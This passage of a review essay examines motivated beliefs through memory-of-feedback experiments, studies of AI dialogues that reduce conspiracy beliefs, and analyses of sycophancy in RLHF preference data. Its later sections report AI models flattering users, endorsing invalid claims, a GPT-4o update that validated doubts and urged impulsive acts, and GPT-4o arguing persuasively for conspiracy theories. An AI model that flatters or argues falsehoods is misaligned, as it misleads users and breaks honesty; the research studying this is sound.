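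Consumers have behaved more as the theory predicts. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a study by Dhar and Wertenbroch in which people would pay relatively more for a healthy product, such as apples, when the alternatives included cookies or steak than when all the options were healthy. Choosing an apple suggests self-control if the alternative is a cookie, but not if it is organic pasta. However, people may also have paid more because an apple looks healthier next to a cookie.

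Van der Weele and von Siemens suggest in the published version that their participants made up self-serving justifications for their choices as "cheap substitutes" for self-signaling. A student who keeps the whole €20 can decide that the Red Cross wastes money, so that the bracelet doesn't remind her of anything shameful. Drobner and Goerg's participants similarly rated an IQ test as less important after bad news. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, treat self-signaling as one of several ways to protect a valued identity, along with avoiding information, updating selectively and forgetting. An experiment that measures only actions that require a sacrifice will miss people who use the other methods.

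## Testing what people remember of good and bad feedback

Researchers find overconfidence even in investors and managers who have had years of feedback. This is surprising because in most experiments people lower their opinion of themselves within minutes of bad news, even if some lower it too little. Repeated feedback, such as a quarterly performance ranking, should therefore eventually correct any overconfidence they started with.

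Motivated beliefs may come from selective memory, where people accept bad news when they hear it but later forget it. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 model, a person can use effort or resources to make bad news harder to recall, and later forms beliefs from what they still remember. To test this, researchers give people feedback, measure some people's beliefs immediately and other people's weeks later, and separately ask them to recall the feedback.

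### An IQ test and a month's delay

The best-known test is Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020). Participants in Bonn had ten minutes to solve ten picture puzzles from an IQ test. The computer ranked each participant in a group with nine people who had taken the test earlier, and participants stated the probability that they were in the top half. They then learned how many of three randomly chosen members of the group they had beaten. Beating two or three counted as good feedback, and beating one or none as bad. Everyone had to type the result back in, so they had at least read it.

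Participants then restated their probability, some at once, some 15 minutes later and some about a month later. They earned more for accurate answers. The first three rows of this table show how far their beliefs had moved, in percentage points:

| When people restated their belief | After good feedback | After bad feedback |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Up 10.2 | Down 13.4 |
| 15 minutes later | Up 11.5 | Down 15.1 |
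| A month later | Up 11.1 | Down 3.8 |
| A month later, expecting a tournament | Up 7.8 | Down 20.5 |

Good feedback had the same effect on people's estimates after a month as on the day they received it, while most of the effect of bad feedback had gone. A general upward drift in beliefs doesn't explain this difference, because in a group that got no feedback, 33% of people raised their estimate over the month, 31% lowered it, and the average hardly changed.

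Weaker performers got more of the bad feedback, and they may also have worse memories. But the feedback also depended partly on which three opponents the computer drew. Someone ranked fifth, for example, had about a 60% chance of good feedback. When Zimmermann compared people with the same rank, the effect of bad feedback still faded by about 11 points more than the effect of good feedback (standard error 4.4).

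### Declining to guess

Another 118 people came back after a month and were asked how many of the three opponents they had beaten. They earned money for the right number, and they could also answer "I don't recall". About 91% of those with good feedback answered correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad feedback. The contrast was sharper among people with the most extreme results:

| Answer after a month | Beat all three | Lost to all three |
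|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 96% | 36% |
| Wrong number | 0% | 26% |
| "I don't recall" | 4% | 38% |

"I don't recall" is an odd answer when a correct one pays, because even someone with no memory of the result had a one-in-four chance of guessing it from the four possible numbers. To see what people normally do when they don't know, Zimmermann showed 45 other participants a list of 20 three-digit numbers for a minute. A minute later, they could earn €2 by picking out which one of four numbers had been on the list. Twenty-five were right, 19 were wrong and only one chose "I don't recall".

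So people who have forgotten something neutral usually guess. Those who had lost to all three opponents often gave up the chance to earn money instead, perhaps because guessing would have made them think about how badly they might have done. But the comparison isn't exact, because picking a number from a list is obviously a game, while inventing a result for one's own IQ test may feel like lying. A closer comparison would use people who had forgotten a *good* result after a month, but there were hardly any such people.

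We also can't tell from the answer whether people had forgotten the result or remembered it but didn't want to write it down. The belief data are evidence against reluctance as the full explanation, because people who answered on the day of the test lowered their stated chances by 13 points or more. If they had been reluctant to record bad news, they should have been reluctant then too.

On average, people with bad feedback remembered beating about 0.25 more opponents than they had. But someone who beat nobody can only err upwards, so careless guessing would produce some of this overestimate. The difference in how often people with good and bad feedback remembered correctly doesn't have this problem.

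### What changes when recall pays more

When Zimmermann raised the payment for a correct answer, the share of people who correctly recalled losing to all three opponents rose from 36% to 79%. Among people who had beaten all three, 89% recalled it correctly for the larger payment, slightly fewer than for the smaller one. Most of the people who failed to report a bad result for a small payment must therefore still have had some memory of it.

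A higher payment for accuracy could make people more willing to report a bad result, or make them search their memory harder. Neither effect shows that they had earlier tried to forget it. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, points out that people who never wanted a biased belief would also try harder when accuracy pays more. If bad results are harder to retrieve, for whatever reason, the extra effort will help most with those.

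Zimmermann also gave some participants a reason to remember their feedback. After the feedback, he told 58 participants that in a month they could enter a tournament, which they would win if they outranked a random member of their group, and that accurate beliefs would help them decide whether to enter. Bad feedback now lowered beliefs by 20.5 points after a month instead of 3.8 (last row of the first table), a difference with a standard error of 5.4. Telling participants only that they would be asked about their rank again had a similar effect.

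The announcement came after the feedback, so it can't have made people read the feedback more carefully. If memory is motivated, people forget bad news when a false belief would do them little harm and remember it when a decision is coming. But an announcement also gives an honest person a reason to write the number down or rehearse it. Doing so would not much improve memory of good feedback, since people remembered it anyway.

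In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, large bonuses did little to reduce wishful thinking except when people could count the dots. Memory may be similar to counting, since a person who wants a better answer can try again to remember.

### Gains and losses on a chosen stock

Zimmermann's participants all received feedback about themselves. To isolate the motive, an experiment also needs people who see the same information but don't care about it. Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2021), in *Investor Memory*, made this comparison with an investment task. In their first experiment, 229 people chose between a safe asset and a risky stock, which could be good and mostly rise or bad and mostly fall. They then watched a series of gains and losses on the stock and recalled them either immediately or a week later.

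After a week, people who had bought the stock remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than had occurred. People who had chosen the safe asset also watched the stock but showed no such bias. The comparison matters because someone who saw mostly losses and later guessed half and half would also overstate the gains, but such guessing should have affected both groups.

The buyers' memories were associated with worse decisions. A week later, 54% of the buyers kept their money in the stock when Bayes' rule favoured the safe asset.

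However, people who buy a stock probably expect more of it, and may remember gains because they expected them. In a second experiment with 498 people, some participants received the stock at random. The memory bias was smaller in this group and no longer statistically significant. Owners of an assigned stock also wanted it to rise, so Gödker and colleagues conclude that the bias protects people's pride in their own choices. But random assignment removes buyers' higher expectations as well as their pride, so confirmation bias remains a possible explanation. The bias also shrank and was no longer significant when the payment for accurate recall rose from $8 to $50, much as in Zimmermann's experiment.

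Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, varied the motive more cleanly by assigning people to profit either from rises or from falls in ten simulated markets. The price process was the same for both groups, but a rise was good news for one and bad news for the other. When participants tried to recall the price movements three days later, their recall was biased towards the movements that favoured them. Faulty recall contributed about as much to their distorted beliefs as faulty updating did.

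Maier and Quint also varied how similar the news items were. In some markets, every rise came with the same story and picture, and so did every fall. In others, each movement had its own. People generally recall past events more easily when something in the present resembles them. When participants put little effort into remembering, repeated stories strengthened the self-serving bias. Reminders can therefore make memory more biased, because people find it easier to recall the events they like.

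### Managers who see their rank every quarter

People in laboratory experiments usually get feedback only once, and little depends on it. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied 239 managers of food and drink shops, whose employer ranked them against each other every quarter. The typical bonus was about 22% of a manager's base pay. Each manager received a table with the full ranking and discussed it with a superior.

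In late 2015, the researchers asked the managers to recall their performance rank from the second quarter. The managers had learned this rank about two months earlier, and they earned $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the truth. About 56% of managers remembered a rank more than ten places better than their true one, while 24% remembered one more than ten places worse. On average, they remembered doing over 30 places better than they had, in a company with up to 300 shops. The best performers remembered accurately. Managers in the bottom fifth have more room to err upwards than downwards, but leaving them out gave similar results.

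The managers also predicted which fifth of the ranking they would reach in the fourth quarter, for a prize of about $22. 47% of the predictions were too high and 17% were too low. That alone doesn't prove overconfidence, as Benoît and Dubra's argument about drivers would suggest, and a formal test could not rule out that the managers were rational and had private information. So Huffman and colleagues used the company's records from eight earlier quarters to work out what each manager should have predicted. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% predicted a better result than the records implied and 21% predicted a worse one. More experienced managers were no less overconfident.

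Managers who remembered their rank as better than it was were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident by this measure (standard error 10 points). Their forecasts also followed the rank they remembered more closely than the rank they had achieved.

Selective memory would produce this link, but the link could also run the other way. A manager who has forgotten her rank may work it out from her general opinion of herself. If that opinion is too high, for whatever reason, both her memory and her forecast will be too high. The researchers adjusted for managers' average past performance, so managers weren't just reporting their usual rank, but they didn't vary how much managers wanted to have done well. They accept that other mistakes may contribute. Some evidence does fit a motive, because memories were most accurate, and least flattering, for a part of the bonus that depended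 mainly on a group of neighbouring shops.

Studies of other groups found similar results. Fernbach and Walters (2021) surveyed about 900 investors and found that they remembered past investments as better than they were, which the researchers think makes them overconfident. According to Huffman and colleagues, Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) reported that students can remember doing better on a test of cognitive ability than they did. Such false memories need more explanation than forgetting does, because the student remembers a wrong answer as right. *Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) suggests that people may recall past choices between sooner and later rewards as more virtuous than they were. But people who had favoured immediate rewards also remembered fewer of their earlier choices, which may mean only that they paid less attention.

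### Forgetting, expectations and mood

People often forget new information without any obvious wish to. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, describe how people accept a correction at first and then drift back towards their earlier beliefs. Bad feedback often corrects an inflated opinion of oneself, so people could forget it for the same reason.

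Good news did not fade in Zimmermann's experiment as bad news did, so forgetting did not affect all feedback equally. But people might forget whatever contradicts their expectations, and bad feedback might contradict them more often. To test this, Zimmermann looked separately at people who had given themselves less than a 60% chance of being in the top half. They still recalled bad feedback correctly 31 percentage points less often than good feedback. Among the 38 people who had put their chances below 50%, and so should not have been surprised by a bad result, the gap was 25 points, or 38 points after adjustment for rank. The groups are small and the unadjusted 25-point gap is not significant, but these results give little support to the idea that expectations fully explain the difference in recall.

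Mood could also explain why people remember good feedback better than bad. People in a good mood recall pleasant things more easily, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. They might therefore remember good results because they already feel good, rather than to make themselves feel good. In *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, Prati and Saucet (2025) repeated Zimmermann's experiment, but just before participants recalled their feedback, they showed them a short video that put them in a positive, neutral or negative mood. If memory simply matches mood, people in a negative mood should remember bad feedback better than good.

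Participants remembered good feedback better even after the unpleasant video, as people in Zimmermann's experiment had. But a video changes feelings only briefly, and earlier research found that the preference for pleasant memories disappears in people who are usually in low spirits and reverses in people with clinical depression. Prati and Saucet therefore ran a similar recall task in a representative survey of Americans, and people who reported relatively low mood also remembered good feedback better. They present this as evidence against an explanation based on mood, not as proof that people forget on purpose.

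### Remembering what one likes to think about

Conlon's own experiment supports a different kind of explanation. People enjoy thinking and talking about their successes, and they remember things better when they go over them. Their memories could therefore become flattering even if they don't want to hold a flattering belief.

Participants listed classes in which they had done well or badly at school or college. Conlon then randomly assigned them to discuss either three of the successes or three of the failures with a language model. A week later, they recalled 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others. They also estimated, for money, what share of the classes on their original list had been successes. The average estimate was 62% among those who had discussed successes and about 45% among those who had discussed failures. Participants seem to have treated the classes they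 remembered as a fair sample of the list, although they knew how the discussion topics had been chosen.

Given the choice, 45% of participants preferred to discuss only successes and 10% only failures. Conlon warned half of them that they would later earn money for an accurate estimate, but the warning did not affect their choices. Only 3% of those who got the warning mentioned possible effects on their memory or beliefs. More than half of those who chose successes said they liked thinking about them or disliked dwelling on failures.

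A belief that forms because someone enjoys recalling good feedback is hard to classify. It isn't an ordinary honest mistake, because it leans towards what she likes and would lean the other way if she preferred to brood on her failures. But she didn't set out to believe it. The distinction matters when a friend corrects the belief, because someone who took comfort in it loses that comfort, while someone who only enjoyed the memories can keep enjoying them and make better decisions.

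This account could explain much of Zimmermann's result. Someone who beat all three opponents may think about it often during the month, while someone who lost to all three may avoid the subject. The account explains the "I don't recall" answers less well. Someone whose memory has faded from disuse still has no reason not to guess when a wrong guess carries no penalty, unless guessing is itself unpleasant.

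### Why more feedback may not help

Even a moderate bias in memory can persist however much experience a person gains. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, model people who remember some experiences more readily than others and treat the ones they remember as everything that happened. Their model covers many memory biases, whereas earlier models each dealt with a particular one. If such a person's behaviour settles down, their choices make sense given the beliefs that best fit the experiences they *remember*. More experience makes the person more confident in these beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate.

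Suppose half of a manager's 100 quarters were good, and she remembers good and bad quarters at the rates in Zimmermann's experiment, about 90% and 50%. She would remember 45 good quarters and 25 bad ones, and conclude that 64% of her quarters were good. After 1,000 quarters, she would still conclude 64%, but with more confidence.

She could correct the error if she knew how her memory worked. Of the 30 quarters she has forgotten, 25 were bad, so she should treat a forgotten quarter as probably bad. Conlon's participants made little or no such correction, even though they had spent part of the first session talking only about successes or only about failures.

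## Belief change in conversations with AI systems

Many psychologists have expected facts to do little to change belief in conspiracy theories. They argue that people adopt such theories to meet a psychological need, such as a need for certainty or control, or to stay loyal to a group. Because believers at some level want the theory to be true, they should ignore or explain away evidence against it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) treated this account as predicting that a good factual argument should not shift these beliefs.

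The participants, Americans recruited online, described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. About 60% then discussed the theory with the model for three rounds, which took around eight minutes. The researchers instructed the model to talk them out of the theory and gave it each person's written reasons, so it could answer the evidence that person found convincing. The other participants talked to it about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

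Belief fell more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both experiments, those who discussed their theory ended about 20% below where they had started. In the first, 27% of them finished below 50, compared with 2% of the control group, and their ratings had not recovered ten days or two months later. The model's arguments seem to have been accurate, since a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true.

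Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the study's researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that the public data contained stray rows. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Their belief still fell by about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments.

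Costello and his co-authors argued that these findings cast doubt on theories that put needs and motives first, though they accepted that motives might still play some role.

### A wish does not cancel the evidence

In Thaler's version of Bayes' rule, a wish adds to the evidence but does not replace it.

Suppose everything a man has read justifies 60% confidence in a conspiracy theory, but he is 80% confident because he wants it to be true. His wish has multiplied the odds by 8/3. An AI then shows him evidence that is three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. How much his confidence changes depends on whether his wish affected only his existing belief or also affects how he interprets the new evidence.

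| | Before the conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| No wish | 60% | 33% |
| A wish that shifted the belief once | 80% | 57% |
| A wish that also acts on the new evidence | 80% | 78% |

In the second row, his belief falls by 23 points, almost as much as the 27 points of somebody with no wish, though he still ends far above what the evidence supports. In the third row he hardly moves, but he too would fall to 57% if the evidence were eight times as likely under one answer as under the other. The simple formula in which people trade comfort against accuracy also predicts that beliefs move, because the chosen belief stays a fixed distance from the Bayesian one.

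The 2024 experiments are therefore good evidence against the claim that psychological needs stop believers from responding to facts, but they don't show that the beliefs were honest mistakes.

To detect a motive, an experimenter would need equally strong arguments for and against a theory, and participants who want different answers. If a wish affects how people weigh new evidence, those who want the theory to be true should move further on an argument for it than on an equally strong argument against it. People who want it to be false should do the reverse. This comparison would miss the wish in the second row, because that wish is already part of the man's belief when the conversation starts. An experimenter would have to change what the man wants to detect it.

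### The facts and the messenger

People might also have changed their beliefs for reasons that had little to do with evidence, such as deference to a machine that seems neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Belief still fell when they announced beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds, presented the conversation as a debate, told the model to inform instead of persuade, or halved the length of its answers. A single tailored message also reduced belief.

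The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, though the model still said that the theory was false. An earlier abstract of *Just the facts*, which covered 1,297 people, reported no effect in this condition. The later version reports a large reduction instead.

The messenger seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another poorly supported belief. The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Confidence fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The conversation may not be essential either. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* that AI-written articles and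 chatbots both reduced belief in election rumours.

So the evidence caused most of the change in belief. But none of these experiments changed what participants wanted, so they don't measure whether participants wished a belief were true, or how strongly.

### The believers who moved least

Wanting a belief to be true should matter most for people who have a lot invested in it, and their beliefs did change less. Among participants in the 2024 experiments who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the conversation lowered belief by only 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4).

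Honest believers might show the same pattern. Evidence that lowers one person's confidence from 80% to 57% lowers it only to 86% for someone who starts at 95%. People who care about a theory have probably also read more in its favour, and may already have heard the best objections. They have had less time to do this with theories that are only days old, and AI conversations seem to work on those too. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched. However, a new theory can appeal to people's wishes as much as an old one.

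In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied theories with long ties to religious identity and prejudice. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one and had some of them discuss it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell by 13.1 points more after these discussions than after a conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than after a bare statement that the belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. People who discussed their theory rated their belief in it at 82 on average before the conversation, 67 just after it and 70 about a month later. Belief had also fallen in the control group by then, and the researchers estimate that about half of the effect remained.

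The conversation worked less well on people who saw Jews least favourably. Hostility is closer to a motive than importance is, because someone who dislikes a group may enjoy believing the worst of it. But hostility can also result from the belief. Among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, correcting the theory raised their opinion of Jews by about 7 points relative to the control group.

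The belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election is another hard case, because Trump's supporters have an obvious reason to want it to be true. In the 2024 experiments, people who named a theory of this kind lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the control group. *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports much smaller effects in two experiments with Republicans. In the main analysis, tailored facts reduced belief in decisive fraud by about 4 points more than flat contradiction did, and about 5 points more than a chat about pets.

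Even those figures depend on which participants the researchers include. In the sample they had specified in advance, the same differences were 2.5 and 2.8 points. In the second experiment, flat contradiction lowered belief by 3.3 points in that sample, slightly more than the facts did. On another question, about the particular claim each person had made, the facts lowered confidence by 3.1 points and contradiction had no effect.

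*Dialogues on Democracy* reports that it had 1,802 participants and that the strongest deniers changed their views the most. This is the opposite of what one would expect if they had the strongest wish to keep their belief, although their belief also had the most room to weaken. A University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, found that views hardly changed, and attributes this to mistrust, certainty, moral conviction and party identity. Its AI also did not always follow its instructions and made unsupported claims, so the arguments may simply have been worse.

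By contrast, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information raised Republicans' trust in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and that the effect was still present two weeks later. Party loyalty alone can't easily explain results this different within one party, so the quality of the arguments and the choice of question must matter a good deal.

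Average results also don't show which participants argued back. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes Brown and colleagues' reanalysis of the original transcripts, in which they found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some dismissed the AI as naive, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." Another would not accept official sources as proof that officials had been open.

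Remarks like these might come from someone looking for an excuse to keep a cherished belief, or from someone who honestly thinks that officials lie and therefore gives their denials little weight. Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people before the conversation what they think the AI is and whose interests they think it serves. That would help to separate the two explanations, although wanting to keep the belief could also shape their answers.

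### Arguing for a theory as well as against it

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) come closer to the test that is needed, because their AI argued in both directions. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75. They then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

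| Version of the model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Without its usual restrictions | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 points | 11.2 points |

The differences in the first two rows are not significant, so the average participant was about as easy to persuade in one direction as the other. People also gave up their new beliefs readily. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory were later told that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief then fell by 17.7 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

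This balance doesn't show that motives were absent. The researchers selected undecided people and did not measure which answer they preferred. If some wanted the theory to be true and others wanted it to be false, their biases could have cancelled out.

The arguments also differed in strength. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker gave the claims for the theories an average accuracy of 70 out of 100, compared with 79 for the claims against them. But participants rated the arguments for the theories as better and said they contained more new information. They may have enjoyed those arguments more, or already heard the other side. When the model had to be accurate, the case for the theories became much less persuasive, partly because the model failed to argue for them in about 15% of those conversations and sometimes argued against them.

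In all three experiments, people with a more conspiratorial outlook responded less to arguments against a conspiracy theory, relative to arguments for one. A wish to believe in conspiracies would have this effect. But the outlook is also partly a prior belief that conspiracies are common, which gives people an honest reason to distrust evidence against another one. The experiments also did not vary the outlook at random.

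### Hearing that the AI favours the other party

An experimenter can randomly vary what people think of the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial. Everyone discussed the question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a picture of OpenAI founder Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

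Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, but by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely changed their minds was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison consider this result the closest to what theories of motivated reasoning predict.

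However, a careful person who hears that a source is slanted has good reason to question it and to give its arguments less weight. The weight she gives an argument should also depend on which way the source leans. If a Republican who supports rent control hears that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control, she should find the argument more convincing, because a left-leaning source would be unlikely to make it. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the views of the person's party.

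People therefore don't seem to have been correcting for the direction of the bias. They may have resisted because the AI appeared to belong to the other side. Or they may have reasoned that a biased source is unreliable on everything, which would be an honest mistake. Strong partisans did not react significantly more than weak ones, which is some evidence against loyalty as the cause. The experiment also did not test an AI with the same supposed bias arguing in favour of people's misconceptions. A general distrust of biased sources should make those arguments less persuasive too.

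### Unpaid ratings and willing participants

All of these studies rely on ratings that had no consequences for participants, most of whom gave them just after an AI had spent several minutes arguing for one answer. Some may have lowered their rating out of politeness or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find, both of which psychologists call demand effects.

Announcing the AI's purpose in advance did not change the results in *Just the Facts*, but this is weak evidence against demand effects, because an AI that keeps arguing against a person's belief makes its purpose plain anyway. The conditions without evidence are more informative. In Rabb and colleagues' experiment, most people did not give way to a flat statement that their belief was false and dangerous, though people eager to please could have. People might still feel more obliged to concede something to a detailed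 reply than to a bare assertion. The effect lasted two months, which also makes politeness a less likely explanation, although people may have remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

Participants earned no bonus for accuracy. As with partisan answers in surveys, some people who endorse a conspiracy theory may only be expressing dislike of a government or party. If a good argument makes these people drop the claim, it hasn't overcome a motivated belief, because they never held the belief. Researchers would find it hard to offer a bonus for many conspiracy theories, because they would have to pay according to an official account that believers reject.

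The participants had also agreed to take part in a survey for money, and probably few of them were active members of conspiracy groups. Costello and his co-authors doubt that many committed believers would choose to talk to a chatbot designed to correct them. If people protect a belief by refusing to hear the other side, as some do when they pay to avoid an opposing article, an experiment that assigns them to a conversation prevents the behaviour that would reveal the motive.

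Participants can still drop out, and in the first of Hopkins and colleagues' experiments on election fraud, 15% of those who chatted with an AI that offered tailored facts did so, compared with 7% of those whose AI simply contradicted them. The longer replies may have bored them. But if those who least wanted to hear the facts left, the results would overstate how open Republicans are to persuasion.

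## What existing human feedback data can show about motivated judgment

Developers train AI models partly on people's opinions of the models' answers. An annotator, usually paid, reads a request with two possible answers and picks the better one. Chatbot users provide similar data when they vote between answers or click a thumbs-up. If these people prefer answers they want to be true, models may learn to give such answers. Developers have collected millions of these judgments, but they usually haven't recorded what the people making them wanted or believed.

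### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can judge every answer that a model produces during training, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that

log odds of preferring answer A to answer B = r(A) − r(B)

If annotators choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the flattering answer's score should end up higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores. A 60% preference adds the same 0.41 whether it comes from a wish, a false belief or a liking for friendly answers.

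A preference for agreement can then make the trained model more agreeable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues, who find, roughly, that this happens if, among the answers the model already gives, those that endorse the user's view score higher on average.

### Where a motive can enter

An annotator may favour an answer that makes their political party look good. Users' stakes are more personal. Someone who asks for comments on their own poem hopes for praise, and someone who describes a quarrel hopes to hear that the other person was wrong.

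People may also choose a comforting answer without believing it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Even if two annotators agree about the user's health, one who cares most about reducing anxiety may prefer an answer that tells the user they are healthy, while one who cares most about referring people to experts may prefer an answer that sends them to a doctor.

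Pay can also change annotators' choices. A fixed fee per comparison rewards speed, and a bonus for matching other annotators rewards guessing their answers. Neither gives annotators a reason to want a claim to be true, so the resulting errors are not motivated beliefs.

Someone's preference for an answer that endorses a false claim has at least four possible explanations: they wanted the claim to be true, honestly believed it, couldn't check it, or liked the answer's tone.

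### Agreement in the training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of annotators' choices published by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Agreement was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%.

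But those views were the user's, and the annotators judged the answers as if they had written the requests themselves. They may have chosen an agreeable answer because they thought the user would find it more helpful.

In a second test, the same researchers took 266 misconceptions and paired convincing answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. Five annotators judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The annotators were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so they had little obvious reason to want the misconceptions to be true. Their inability to check the answers explains the result better than a motive would, though some annotators may have believed the misconceptions themselves.

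Agreeing with the user isn't a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. They graded 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

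| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own self | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

Much of the preference for agreement was for answers that agreed with valid claims. The preferred answer was also more likely to agree when it shouldn't have, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

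The largest figure, 23.4 points for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena, could reflect either a motive or an honest mistake. These voters are users of the site comparing answers for themselves, so they may favor answers that tell them they were right. But people who make an invalid claim usually believe it, so they would honestly judge an answer that endorses it to be better. The last row is evidence against a general taste for flattery, because that motive should be strongest for people's opinions of themselves.

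The preference for agreement was also stronger when users seemed hostile to disagreement. These users may want agreement more, or they may be more certain of their views. When more was at stake, the preference rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. We can't infer a motive from either change, because someone with a lot to lose has more reason to want both reassurance and the truth.

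The overall preference for agreement appeared with all three AI graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried. But the graders often disagreed about individual answers, so the figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain.

### Tone and layout

*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. These results fit a preference for a warm tone better than a preference for a particular conclusion.

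People also have preferences that wanting something to be true can't explain, such as a preference for lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of training data in which annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one. By comparison, when two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time.

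Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested flattery more directly, by rewriting answers to make them more flattering while trying to keep everything else the same. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Some of the flattery in AI models may therefore come from developers' use of AI judges instead of people. But the researchers generated the opinions in these requests, so the people judging the answers had little personal stake in those opinions. Users may react differently when an answer flatters their own opinion.

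### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

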